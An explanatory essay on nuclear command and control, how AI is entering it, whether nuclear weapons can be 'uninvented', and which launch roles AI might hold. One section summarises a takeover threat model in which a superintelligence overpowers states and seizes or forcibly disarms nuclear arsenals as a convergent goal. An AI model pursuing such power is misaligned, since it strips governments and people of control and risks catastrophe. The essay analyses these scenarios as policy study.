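# Could AI systems come to control nuclear weapons, and threaten each other with them?

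## Who can order a nuclear strike today?

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. In all nine, a person or a small group of people decides whether to use them. Artificial intelligence (AI) has so far played a supporting role. Researchers and officials now debate whether AI systems could come to make the decision themselves, and some ask what would happen if several AI systems held nuclear weapons and could threaten one another.

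Those arrangements are called nuclear command and control. They include the people, procedures and equipment a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and send and carry out the order. Specialists often write NC3, short for nuclear command, control and communications. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, cites some estimates that the American version consists of about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Pentagon to spend $154 billion on maintaining and modernising it between 2025 and 2034.

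*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, and most of the rest were retired Russian and American warheads awaiting dismantling. About 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft. Of those, between 2,100 and 2,200 were on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

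Russia and the United States together own about 83 per cent of the usable warheads. Kristensen and Korda estimate the Russian stockpile at around 4,400, which leaves roughly 3,700 for the United States. China has about 620, up from 600 a year earlier. India has 190, according to National Herald's *India deploys 12 nuclear warheads on missiles in peacetime, says SIPRI* (2026), and Pakistan has around 170, according to South Asian Voices (2026). France, the United Kingdom, Israel and North Korea have fewer than 700 combined. Outsiders now find all these estimates harder to check because New START, the treaty under which Washington and Moscow declared their deployed strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

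### From warning to launch

More is publicly known about the American procedure than about any other. Its most demanding case is a surprise attack by Russian missiles. The US Space Force's infrared satellites would first detect the heat of the rising missiles, and its ground radars would track them later in their flight.

A warning network then combines the sensor readings so that officers can assess whether an attack is under way. It relies on "dual phenomenology", officials' term for using two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. This makes a fault that affects only one kind of sensor less likely to be mistaken for an attack. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) points out that much of the equipment is partly automatic, but that human operators still interpret its output.

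If the warning holds up, the president joins an emergency conference in which the defense secretary and senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, describe the attack and set out the options. A separate Congressional Research Service brief on launch authority, the recognised power to order the use of nuclear weapons, shows that these advisers have little formal power. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was part of a "chain of communication" but not in the chain of command for a nuclear launch. In the United States, only the president has launch authority. The president needs nobody's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order.

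A military aide stays close to the US president with a case, the "football", which reportedly contains a book of prepared war plans. The president chooses one of these plans or, if time permits, asks US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters responsible for nuclear forces, to prepare an alternative. To prove their identity, the president gives officers at the Pentagon codes from a card known as the "biscuit", but these codes do not themselves launch any weapons.

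The order then goes out through the Pentagon and STRATCOM. Hardened satellites carry it, and aircraft can take over if an attack has destroyed the command centres on the ground. The E-4B, a modified Boeing 747, serves as a flying command post. The E-6B relays orders to submerged submarines, and its crew can also launch land-based missiles from the air.

Submarine crews, bomber crews and officers in underground launch centres check that the order is authentic and then carry it out. Unlike a bomber, a ballistic missile cannot be recalled after launch.

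All of this has to happen quickly. A missile from Russian territory takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half as long. Some analysts estimate that, after the time needed for the other steps, the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, has described the system as "designed for speed and decisiveness".

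A president has to hurry only if he or she wants to fire before the incoming warheads land. This is called launch on warning, though American officials usually say launch under attack. The alternative is to wait and strike back afterwards. A state that can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack has a second-strike capability. The United States has one, chiefly because its submarines are hard to find. Critics of launch on warning argue that without this option a president would have to wait for better information, and so would have time to discover a false alarm. Its defenders reply that the president is already free to wait, and that having both options helps deter an attack.

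Many nuclear decisions would not begin with a warning of an attack. Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force lieutenant general who once ran the Pentagon's joint AI centre, notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that leaders in some crises would have days or weeks to deliberate. The United States has never renounced first use, so a president could order a strike with no enemy missile in the air. Officers are required to obey only legal orders, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

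### Russia, China and the smaller arsenals

Under Russia's published doctrine, last revised in November 2024, only the president can decide to use nuclear weapons. But the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a briefcase terminal connected to the command network, and outside analysts disagree on whether the president could act without the other two. The General Staff transmits the order, and by several Western accounts it can also send launch commands directly to missiles, bypassing the crews on site. Like the United States, Russia has warning satellites and radars, and it keeps enough missiles on alert to launch before an attack arrives.

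China's arrangements are more obscure, and most descriptions of them come from foreign analysts. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026), a survey for SIPRI, draws on one such description, a 2024 study that places authority with the Central Military Commission, the body through which the Communist Party leadership commands the armed forces. According to the study, the order in a nuclear campaign would "most likely" pass directly from the commission to the launch units, bypassing the regional joint commands that run conventional operations.

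The larger difference is how ready China's weapons are before any order is given. China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and Kristensen and Korda believe that it stores the vast majority of its warheads apart from their missiles. Troops would therefore usually have to fetch and mount the warheads before a launch. This is changing slightly. Kristensen and Korda think that China may have had up to 34 warheads with operational forces in January 2026, and the Pentagon reports that it has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos. China is also building an early-warning system. With ready missiles and reliable warning, its leaders would for the first time have a practical option to launch before enemy warheads landed. They would then have about ten minutes to decide, as the American president does.

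In India, only the Political Council, chaired by the prime minister, may authorise nuclear use. A second council, led by the national security adviser, advises it and carries out its directives. In the United Kingdom, each prime minister writes letters to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has wiped out the government.

### Always and never

Every nuclear state wants its weapons to always work when the rightful authority orders their use and never go off otherwise. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control official at the White House, describes this requirement in nearly these words in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* and connects it to what engineers call positive and negative controls. Positive controls make sure that a valid order gets through and takes effect. Negative controls prevent any other launch or detonation, whether by accident, thieves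 or rogue officers.

The two demands conflict, since any lock that stops an intruder might also stop a legitimate crew whose link to headquarters has failed. States balance them differently. The United States fits many of its weapons with permissive action links, coded locks that keep a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. British submarines have no such locks, and the United Kingdom relies instead on procedure and crew discipline. It accepts some extra risk of an unauthorized launch so that its submarines could still fire after an attack on London.

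Two-person rules guard against a disloyal or unstable person acting alone. In an American launch centre, two officers must act together to send a launch command, and under normal conditions a second crew in another centre must send one as well. The rules also cover maintenance, so no technician works alone on a warhead.

Physical custody is the oldest safeguard and in some ways the strictest. Guards, vaults and fences keep people away from the weapons, and a state that stores its warheads apart from its missiles cannot fire them by mistake, whatever its computers show. But separate storage also delays a deliberate launch and leaves the weapons vulnerable to an enemy who strikes the depots first. These drawbacks help explain why India, which long kept the two apart, may now sometimes place about a dozen warheads on missiles in peacetime, according to SIPRI's 2026 estimates.

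The weapons have also changed. Vaddi recalls the 1980 accident in Arkansas in which an American Titan II missile exploded in its silo and threw its warhead clear. The United States has since given up liquid-fuelled intercontinental missiles and reduced its use of sensitive explosives in warheads. Vaddi thinks the old kinds of accidents and false alarms are now much less likely, though still possible.

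### What machines did before AI

Debates about automation classify systems by the human's place in the "loop". A human in the loop must approve an action before the system can take it, as with an American missile crew. A human on the loop can only interrupt a system that acts by itself, as with the operator of an air-defence battery that fires at incoming rockets unless told to stop. When the human is out of the loop, the system acts without approval and no one can interrupt it.

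Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who helped draft the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, dislikes these terms. Saalman reports that he thinks they suggest continuous human oversight from launch to impact, which nobody has over a guided missile after launch. His objection is fair for weapons in flight, but the terms are still useful for the decision to launch, provided one also asks where the person who approves it gets their information.

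Much of that information has come from machines for half a century. The best-known failure occurred on 26 September 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the control centre for the Soviet Union's warning satellites. The computers reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real American first strike would be unlikely to begin with five missiles, that the satellite system was new and not yet trustworthy, and that ground radars had picked up nothing. Investigators afterwards traced the signals to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

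The evidence doesn't show that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, as popular accounts often claim. He had no authority to launch anything, and a report of an attack would have gone to senior officers who had other sensors and their own doubts. But tensions were very high, since Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner a few weeks earlier, and nobody can say how those officers would have reacted to a confirmed warning. Petrov's most telling reason for doubting the alarm was his sense of how a war would plausibly start, which the software didn't account for when it rated the quality of a signal.

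American warning systems gave false alarms too. In 1979 a training program fed a simulated Soviet attack into live warning displays, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip caused false reports of incoming missiles. In each case officers checked the alarm against data from other sensors and found no attack.

Soviet planners also gave machines a role in retaliation. Their system, Perimeter, is the standard example of a dead hand, a system meant to ensure retaliation, wholly or partly automatically, if the leadership is killed or cut off. According to an essay by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, which appeared in Bulgarian as *Армагедон на автопилот* ("Armageddon on autopilot"), Perimeter monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack and, if it could not reach the top leadership, could automatically pass launch authority to a lower-ranking human operator.

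Most of the detail came after the Cold War from former Soviet officers and engineers, including Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on nuclear communications. In their account, the leadership first had to switch the system on, presumably in a crisis. Sensors then checked for signs of nuclear explosions, such as flashes, shock waves and radiation, while other equipment tested whether the links to the General Staff still worked. If there had been explosions and the links had failed, authority passed to a small duty crew in a deep bunker. The crew could then fire command rockets, which would fly across the country and broadcast the launch order to the surviving missiles.

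Perimeter therefore transferred the authority to launch but left the last step to people. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet designers had considered a version with no crew and rejected it. Some writers have nevertheless described Perimeter as fully automatic. Because the evidence rests largely on participants' memories, outsiders cannot rule out that the designers built in more automation than they later admitted. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system existed and was on duty, but it is not publicly known how Russia has modernised it or whether it is active in peacetime.

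Yarynich defended the idea as safer, because a leader who trusts that retaliation will happen anyway has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. A few American strategists have since called for a similar U.S. system.

### AI in nuclear systems in 2026

Perimeter and the warning computers of 1983 followed rules that engineers had written. Most current AI uses machine learning, in which software derives rules from many examples. Such software can find patterns that no programmer could specify, but it is harder to inspect and predict.

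Because all nine nuclear-armed states are secretive, outsiders must partly guess how much AI has entered nuclear command. Kristensen and Korda consider it clear that machine learning now contributes to the development and operation of many nuclear command systems. They add that analysts assume it mainly supports tasks such as predicting when equipment needs maintenance, running training simulators and routinely monitoring the forces, and that it has no role in launch authority, targeting or advice in a crisis.

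Saalman's survey adds examples from the United States, including diagnostic tools for command equipment and maintenance planning for the B-52 bomber. The agency that looks after American warheads has a strategy for using AI to speed up design, manufacture and inspection, and the national laboratories use OpenAI's models. For China, Saalman lists missile guidance, radars and early-warning platforms. The evidence for India is thinner and mostly concerns the production of nuclear-capable missiles. Where officials are silent, the survey relies on technical journals, the press and industry reports, and it includes drones and other equipment only loosely linked to nuclear forces. It gives a much better idea of where AI may be present than of how far commanders rely on it.

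Early warning is where AI could soonest affect what a president hears. Agahi writes that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software estimates whether an object is a missile from features such as its speed, shape and altitude. Other proposals would compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or look for odd readings that suggest a broken sensor. Such tools have no data from real nuclear attacks to train on. One might have recognised the reflections that misled the Soviet satellites, but only if its training data had included something similar.

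In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, began a more ambitious project. It asked companies for software to merge video, satellite images, radar and classified intelligence into a continuously updated picture of missile and space threats. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the software should produce results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. It should also issue alerts with a confidence score, for use with an analyst in the loop, with a human on the loop or in automated workflows. The request for proposals describes what the Pentagon wants, not what it already has. The software would track threats and have no role in releasing nuclear weapons, but the emergency conference would discuss this kind of picture of incoming missiles.

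Observers disagree about how quickly militaries are bringing AI into nuclear operations. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, told War on the Rocks in June 2026 that this work was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some of it continued, such as work on the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems, but the department was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. It had used AI for intelligence and planning in its recent operations in Iran. Three months later, Kimball wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to put AI tools into their conventional systems and nuclear command and control.

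The two statements conflict less than they seem to. Scharre and Depp rank the Pentagon's priorities, and even a low priority can involve a lot of work in a department of that size. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association and is arguing for new restraints, covers conventional and nuclear systems in one sentence and names no nuclear programme. Scharre and Depp's judgement is more specific about American nuclear systems and fits better with the modest uses that SIPRI's researchers describe.

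SIPRI and Shanahan differ in a similar way. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its command systems or formal decision procedures. He expected this to change within a decade, and thought it almost certain that AI would enter neighbouring systems that feed into the nuclear ones. The disagreement depends largely on what counts as integration. An engineer would include software that predicts when a radio will fail, while someone worried about launch decisions would consider it irrelevant.

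Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear policy and later on AI in the US government, told ChinaTalk that keeping AI out of nuclear command entirely would be a serious mistake because it could greatly improve warning and detection. McGuire thinks the first decision to use a nuclear weapon should stay with the president. In 2024, the United States and China affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. There is no public evidence that any of the nine nuclear-armed states has given that decision to an AI system, but far more is public about the United States than about Russia, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, for which there is almost no information.

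## Does "weapons cannot be uninvented" mean AI systems will inherit them?

One argument for expecting AI systems to control nuclear weapons in the long run begins with an old saying, that the weapons cannot be uninvented. If the weapons are here for good, and AI systems one day become the most powerful actors in the world, it may seem that the weapons must end up with them. Set out in steps, the argument is:

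1. The knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons will last.
2. So the weapons, or the ability to rebuild them, will last.
3. Whoever holds decisive power in the world will control them.
4. AI systems may come to hold such power.
5. So control of nuclear weapons may pass to AI systems.

Scholars of disarmament have debated the first two steps for more than forty years, nearly always with human governments in mind. There is much less work on the steps about power, and almost all of it is theoretical.

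### Knowledge as a deterrent

The American writer Jonathan Schell accepted that knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons was permanent and based a disarmament plan on it. New Paradigms Forum's *Learning to Speak Disarmament in the Language of Security* traces the idea to a 1978 conversation between Schell and William Shawn of *The New Yorker*. Schell developed it in his book *The Abolition* (1984). McFarlane (1984), in a review also titled *The Abolition*, explains that if states took the warheads off their missiles, annihilation would be as far away as the time needed to put them back. If they dismantled the warheads too, that time would grow to months or years.

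Schell thought governments could accept this because each would know that the others could rearm. The ability to rebuild weapons would then serve as a deterrent, as finished weapons do now. Specialists later called this arrangement weaponless deterrence.

People soon disagreed about how long rebuilding would take. In October 1984 a reader wrote to The New York Review of Books that Schell hoped states could rearm in about a month. Solly Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, replied that no country could do this after getting rid of all its weapons, but he gave no estimate. The length of the delay matters a great deal to the argument about AI, because a state that could rebuild its arsenal in a month would hardly have given it up, while a delay of ten years would give other states time to notice and respond.

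In a later essay, *The Power of Abolition*, Schell still held that the capacity to build nuclear weapons "can never be entirely erased", so he wanted the work of abolition to continue after the last warhead was gone. The final step would be a law making possession a crime against humanity. He also conceded that if a country as strong as Russia broke the agreement, the others could do nothing to stop it except rearm.

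Thomas Schelling, who won the Nobel prize in economics for his work on conflict and cooperation, agreed that states would keep the ability to rebuild, and thought this would make a disarmed world dangerous. He was responding to a campaign for abolition that Henry Kissinger and three other American statesmen had started in 2007. In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (Schelling, 2009), he complained that hardly anyone had asked whether such a world would be safer than one with some nuclear weapons.

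Schelling treated "having the bomb" as a matter of how many weapons a government could produce and how soon. He compared it to Switzerland's army, which did not really exist but could exist tomorrow if the Swiss decided on it today. Former nuclear states would keep trained people and equipment. He also doubted that inspectors could find every hidden stock of bomb material, since enough plutonium for a weapon would fit in his refrigerator's freezer. A responsible government would have to assume that others had kept some material.

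In a serious crisis, therefore, every former nuclear state would hurry to rearm before its rivals did. The first to succeed might attack the others' facilities while demanding surrender, threaten to attack unless they admitted inspectors to find and shut down their programmes, or try to kill their leaders. Schelling also saw a more hopeful possibility, in which the rivals agreed to rebuild small, matching arsenals under the inspections already in place. But he wrote that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis", and expected the urge to strike first to dominate.

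Christopher Ford, a former American diplomat who studied the problem in detail, raises a similar worry in the Hudson Institute's *Nuclear Deterrence with Unusable Weapons*. He points out that a state that expected to rebuild more slowly than its rival would have a reason to start sooner. Each side would also be tempted to bomb the other's facilities with conventional weapons.

Schell (2008), in *A Powerful Peace*, called the danger of one cheat bullying a disarmed world "greatly exaggerated". Neither Schell nor Schelling had much evidence to cite, because no group of nuclear states has ever disarmed together. Schelling's best precedent is the Second World War, which began when no state had nuclear weapons and during which the United States invented, built and used them. He also compared a disarmed world with an unusually calm nuclear one. In 2009 he saw no sign of an arms race among the existing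 nuclear powers, but by September 2026 Kimball described the United States, China and Russia as seeking larger deployed arsenals. This change weakens Schelling's case for leaving things as they were, but doesn't affect his claim that the ability to rebuild the weapons would outlast them.

### Can a state forget how to build a bomb?

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi make the best-known challenge to that claim in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They argue that building a bomb, like riding a bicycle, depends partly on tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people cannot fully write down. This knowledge may be lost when the last person who has it dies, even if libraries preserve all the explicit knowledge. If states designed and built no weapons for about two generations, later designers would have to reinvent much of the craft.

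MacKenzie sets out the evidence at length in a version of the paper in *Knowing Machines*, starting with the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. The physicist Eugene Wigner told a colleague that building a bomb would be easy once the material was available. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, thought in 1942 that about six theorists could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years after the first plans, the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

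The two sociologists also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the American weapons laboratories. Designers told them that a newcomer with the right training in physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One estimated that the country had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. Another had tried to write a classified textbook of everything a designer needed to know and given up.

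Other countries found that a design on paper was not enough. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of an American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but took four years to make their version, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos but still needed five years. It had planned for a research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers. American officials said that China gave Pakistan a proven design, which Pakistani engineers took several years to master.

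These histories don't isolate the effect of tacit knowledge. Nearly every programme had to produce its own bomb material while it worked on the design, so nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. The American designers had a reason to stress the importance of their judgement, since many wanted to keep nuclear testing legal. The first tests of the foreign programmes that MacKenzie examined all seem to have worked, which would be surprising if the missing skills were very hard to recover. North Korea's first test, in 2006, is a partial exception, because the explosion was much smaller than it had told China to expect, but by 2017 it had tested a far more powerful device.

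MacKenzie also concedes that later builders would know the task is possible, which the first ones did not, and could draw on skills from civilian nuclear power and conventional arms. He and Spinardi could not rule out a quick route to a crude weapon. In their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they therefore make the moderate claim that states could reinvent the weapons after disarming, but with much more difficulty than most people assume.

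Modern arsenals would be harder to recover than crude bombs. Ford's *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (2010) lists retaining skilled staff and relearning lost skills among the main obstacles to weaponless deterrence. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes a passage in which he distinguishes many levels of weapons knowledge. Some experts told him that workers who had never built or tested a weapon might barely be able to reproduce current American warheads quickly and reliably. So only basic knowledge is certain to last, and it would support a smaller and less reliable arsenal than today's.

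### Could AI restore lost know-how?

AI might make this kind of forgetting less likely. In the 1990s MacKenzie described tacit knowledge as a major barrier to putting human expertise into machines. Machine learning lowers that barrier, because experts no longer have to put everything they know into words. A former nuclear state could use AI to search old records, preserve what retired designers remember and train their replacements. MacKenzie also notes that the line between tacit and explicit knowledge moves as machines take over skills.

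But AI can only learn a skill from some record of it, and the relevant records are secret and incomplete. The designers the sociologists interviewed already had some of the world's fastest computers and programs of up to a million lines, but they insisted that the programs were approximations they had to correct against real tests. During a pause in testing that began in 1958, laboratory staff came to trust their calculations more. One veteran recalled that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". Likewise, if an AI system reconstructed a lost design, nobody could be sure it worked without building and testing something.

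Iraq's programme before 1991 shows the limits of substituting purchased technology for experience. Iraq had money, computers, weapons-related software and plenty of specialised foreign equipment, but after about fifteen years it still had no bomb. MacKenzie blames a shortage of skilled people for much of the delay. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 also contributed. AI tutors might have helped with the skills shortage, but Iraq was also failing to produce enough bomb material.

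Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which is highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and obtaining it would remain a bottleneck however capable software became. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists it first among the requirements for a state that wants nuclear weapons. Producing it takes large plants, and in past programmes this has required far more money and staff than designing the weapons. At the peak of construction, 45,000 people were building the American plutonium reactors at Hanford. Better software might improve such plants, but somebody would still have to build, supply and run them, and satellites and inspectors would have a chance to detect this activity.

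The bottleneck matters less if old fissile material is still around. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimates that the world has more than 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and more than 500 tonnes of separated plutonium. Both will remain usable for thousands of years, far longer than any warhead, which needs regular inspection and new parts. States can reduce these stocks. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons uranium and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel, but a parallel agreement to dispose of plutonium failed. If former nuclear states kept such stocks and used AI to rebuild faster, the race to rearm that Schelling described would leave less time for anyone to intervene.

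### Abolition without uninvention

Even if nobody ever forgets how to make nuclear weapons, states could still get rid of them. Chemists still know how to make sarin and mustard gas, yet in July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stockpiles that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had declared, which once totalled more than 72,000 tonnes. The ban has not held perfectly. Syria used nerve gas after joining, and Britain holds Russia responsible for a nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury in 2018. But chemical weapons, which many armies once stocked in bulk, are now illegal almost everywhere and absent from most war plans.

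Common Dreams' *Not Stuck with Nuclear Weapons* argues that people drop a technology when it stops being useful, whether or not they remember how it works. Its examples include a plan by the physicist Edward Teller to dig seaports with hydrogen bombs. However, the comparison with chemical weapons probably makes nuclear weapons look easier to give up than they are. Armies found gas awkward to use, and the strongest states could give it up knowing they had a more frightening weapon in reserve, whereas no such substitute for nuclear weapons exists today.

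South Africa is the only state to have built nuclear weapons itself and then given them up. It made six during the 1970s and 1980s. President F. W. de Klerk ordered them dismantled as the Cold War ended, the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and de Klerk revealed the programme to parliament in 1993. International inspectors examined the sites and records and concluded that the weapons were gone. The scientists still had their knowledge, and South Africa kept much of the uranium, but it has not rebuilt the weapons in more than thirty years.

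South Africa's disarmament was an easy case in some ways, because the arsenal was small and secret and no nuclear-armed rival threatened the country. But de Klerk's white minority government destroyed the weapons while it was preparing to negotiate its own replacement. Many observers suspect that it did not want a government led by the African National Congress to inherit the bomb, though de Klerk gave the improved security situation as his reason. Whatever the motive, the government that came to power in 1994 inherited no nuclear weapons because its predecessor had destroyed them.

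A larger state would have more to take apart. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats a weapons complex as a system of materials, skills, institutions and shared meanings, and argues that disarmament becomes harder to reverse as states unravel all of them together. Loss of tacit knowledge is one part of this. Nuclear weapons exist in 2026 because nine states pay to maintain them, and in Ritchie's approach permanence is a matter of degree and largely something governments choose.

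### Would the most powerful actor control the weapons?

The next step, that decisive power brings control of the weapons, is plausible mainly because "decisive power" can mean two things. If it means the ability to overcome any opponent, including a nuclear-armed one, then control of the weapons is already part of the definition. If it means having the strongest economy, the best technology or the greatest intelligence, history is evidence against the claim. The United States was the richest country throughout the Cold War but never controlled the Soviet arsenal, and it does not control North Korea's today. Nuclear weapons are attractive to weaker states because they limit what a stronger opponent can do.

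Whether AI systems could gain either kind of power is disputed. In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger give a reason why AI systems might seek it. If a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people, had goals covering the whole world, then states, developers or other AI systems could get in its way. It would have reason to overpower them whatever its final goal was, so even a system meant to benefit people might arm itself. The chapter mentions nuclear weapons among the means, and cites a suggestion that an AI system would be more likely to seize existing ones than to build a visible army.

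The argument depends heavily on what goals AI systems are assumed to have. If people built a system for limited tasks and it stopped when told to, it would have no rivals to defeat. Turchin and Denkenberger set such systems aside, reasoning that they would probably have little effect on world events. This is doubtful, because an AI system could run much of an economy without aiming to rule it. Large companies and central banks already greatly influence nuclear-armed states without controlling their warheads.

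An AI system that could take the weapons might dismantle them instead. If it depended on power stations and data centres, it would have good reason to remove an arsenal that could destroy them, especially while people or rival systems could still use it. In one scenario in Turchin and Denkenberger's chapter, a superintelligence disarms the nuclear states using technology that does not yet exist. They point out that the states would regard this as an act of war. Such disarmament would end human control of nuclear weapons without any AI system inheriting them.

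The weapons might also become obsolete. An AI system that could disable an opponent's computers or stop its missiles might find nuclear explosives too crude and destructive to be worth keeping. But obsolete weapons can take a long time to disappear, and an old warhead is as destructive as a new one. If several AI systems had similar power, each might also keep nuclear weapons for fear that the others would.

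AI systems might leave nuclear weapons under human control, either because their designers made them respect human authority or because governments never connected them to the launch system. Governments at least say they want this. Kimball sees a growing international consensus that machines must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch, but he adds that states have not agreed on definitions or a means of enforcement.

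### From possible to likely

People sometimes turn the argument into a prediction by saying that if the weapons last forever and there is some chance each year that an AI system gains control, it must happen eventually. The arithmetic is correct under those assumptions. With a constant yearly chance of one in a thousand, the chance of at least one transfer over a thousand years is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, and it keeps rising towards certainty. The one in a thousand is illustrative, since nobody has measured the real figure.

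The conclusion changes if the yearly chance falls. If it starts at one in a thousand and halves every ten years as states improve their safeguards, the total chance never rises above about 2 per cent, however long the weapons exist. The outcome is certain only if the yearly chance stays high enough for long enough, and the fact that nuclear knowledge lasts does not show that it will.

Permanent abolition would also prevent AI systems from inheriting nuclear weapons, if it happened before one gained control of them. If the yearly chance of an AI system gaining control is *p* and the yearly chance of permanent abolition is *a*, the chance that an AI system gains control first is *p* / (*p* + *a*). With *p* at 0.1 per cent and *a* at 0.4 per cent, that chance is one in five. Schelling's objection applies here, because abolition that states could reverse in a crisis would only interrupt the risk.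 Destroying bomb material and making weapons slower to rebuild would lengthen the interruption.

The argument does prove that the possibility will last. The basic knowledge will almost certainly survive, the material could last for millennia, and no treaty can guarantee that every future government will keep to it. As long as powerful AI systems can also exist, nobody can rule out that one of them will someday control nuclear weapons. But the argument doesn't show how likely that is. A forecast would need estimates of how likely governments are to hand over control, gradually come to depend on machines, or lose the weapons by force.

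## Would a government share launch authority with AI on purpose?

A government could give an AI system a part in launching nuclear weapons without letting it start a war. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a meeting in Washington where more than 60 specialists from government, industry and research discussed possible roles for AI. Even within force direction, the military's term for passing orders to the weapons, they saw roles ranging from only helping messages get through to having its own launch authority.

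The most modest arrangement is for AI only to advise, which gives it no formal authority over a launch. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, suggests that AI could let an American president under attack change a prepared plan on the spot, for instance by sparing some targets, and estimate the harm to civilians from each version. The specialists in Washington, however, thought AI support for such decisions could carry extreme risks.

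An AI system could also hold a second key that can only block a launch. It would be like an extra officer in a launch centre who can refuse to take part but cannot fire anything alone.

In another arrangement, a person gives the order and AI carries it out. TWZ's *This Is How the Military Wants AI to Help Control America's Nuclear* quotes an American general who wants AI to find the fastest and most secure route for a message "from the decision maker to the shooter", since an enemy may have compromised some of the links. On ChinaTalk, Vaddi imagined a much larger role for AI, in which a president approves a general plan and autonomous weapons already in the region attack their targets without further approval. McGuire expects that people would delegate many decisions once nuclear weapons had been used, possibly including further launches. Ford sees some logic in full autonomy during an all-out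 nuclear war, when the aim would be to destroy the enemy's remaining weapons quickly. He compares it to a warship's crew switching its guns to automatic when several missiles are approaching.

A state could go further and let AI decide on a launch if its leaders were dead or out of contact. This would be Perimeter without the duty crew, the version that Soviet designers considered and rejected.

Finally, AI could order a launch while the leaders were alive and reachable. Hardly anyone defends this without conditions. In the *PONI Live Debate* (2025) at CSIS, a Washington think tank, the aerospace specialist Sarah Mineiro argued for using AI almost everywhere in nuclear command, except to release the weapons automatically.

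### A key that can only block

An AI with a blocking key cannot start a war, but it could stop a launch that the government wants. It could also prevent mistaken launches. Suppose, using invented numbers, that after a false alarm the human side wrongly orders a launch 1 time in 100, and the AI wrongly agrees 1 time in 10. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong 1/100 × 1/10, or 1 time in 1,000. Even an AI that makes this many mistakes would cut the chance of a mistaken launch to a tenth of what it was.

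Now suppose the attack is real and the order is valid. Without the AI, the order fails 1 per cent of the time, perhaps because a radio link is down. If the AI wrongly blocks 5 per cent of valid orders, the order gets through 0.99 × 0.95 of the time, or about 94 per cent. The AI therefore raises the failure rate from 1 per cent to about 6 per cent.

The trade-off reverses if the AI can also launch by itself. With the same error rates, a valid retaliation would fail only if both the humans and the AI failed, which would happen 1 time in 2,000 (0.01 × 0.05). But a false alarm would lead to a launch if either was wrong, which would happen in about 11 per cent of false alarms (1 − 0.99 × 0.90). A blocking key helps with the "never" half of the always/never requirement but weakens the "always" half, and a dead hand does the opposite.

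For a state with a large arsenal, the blocking key looks like the better choice, because an enemy would hardly feel safe attacking even if the chance of retaliation fell from 99 per cent to 94.

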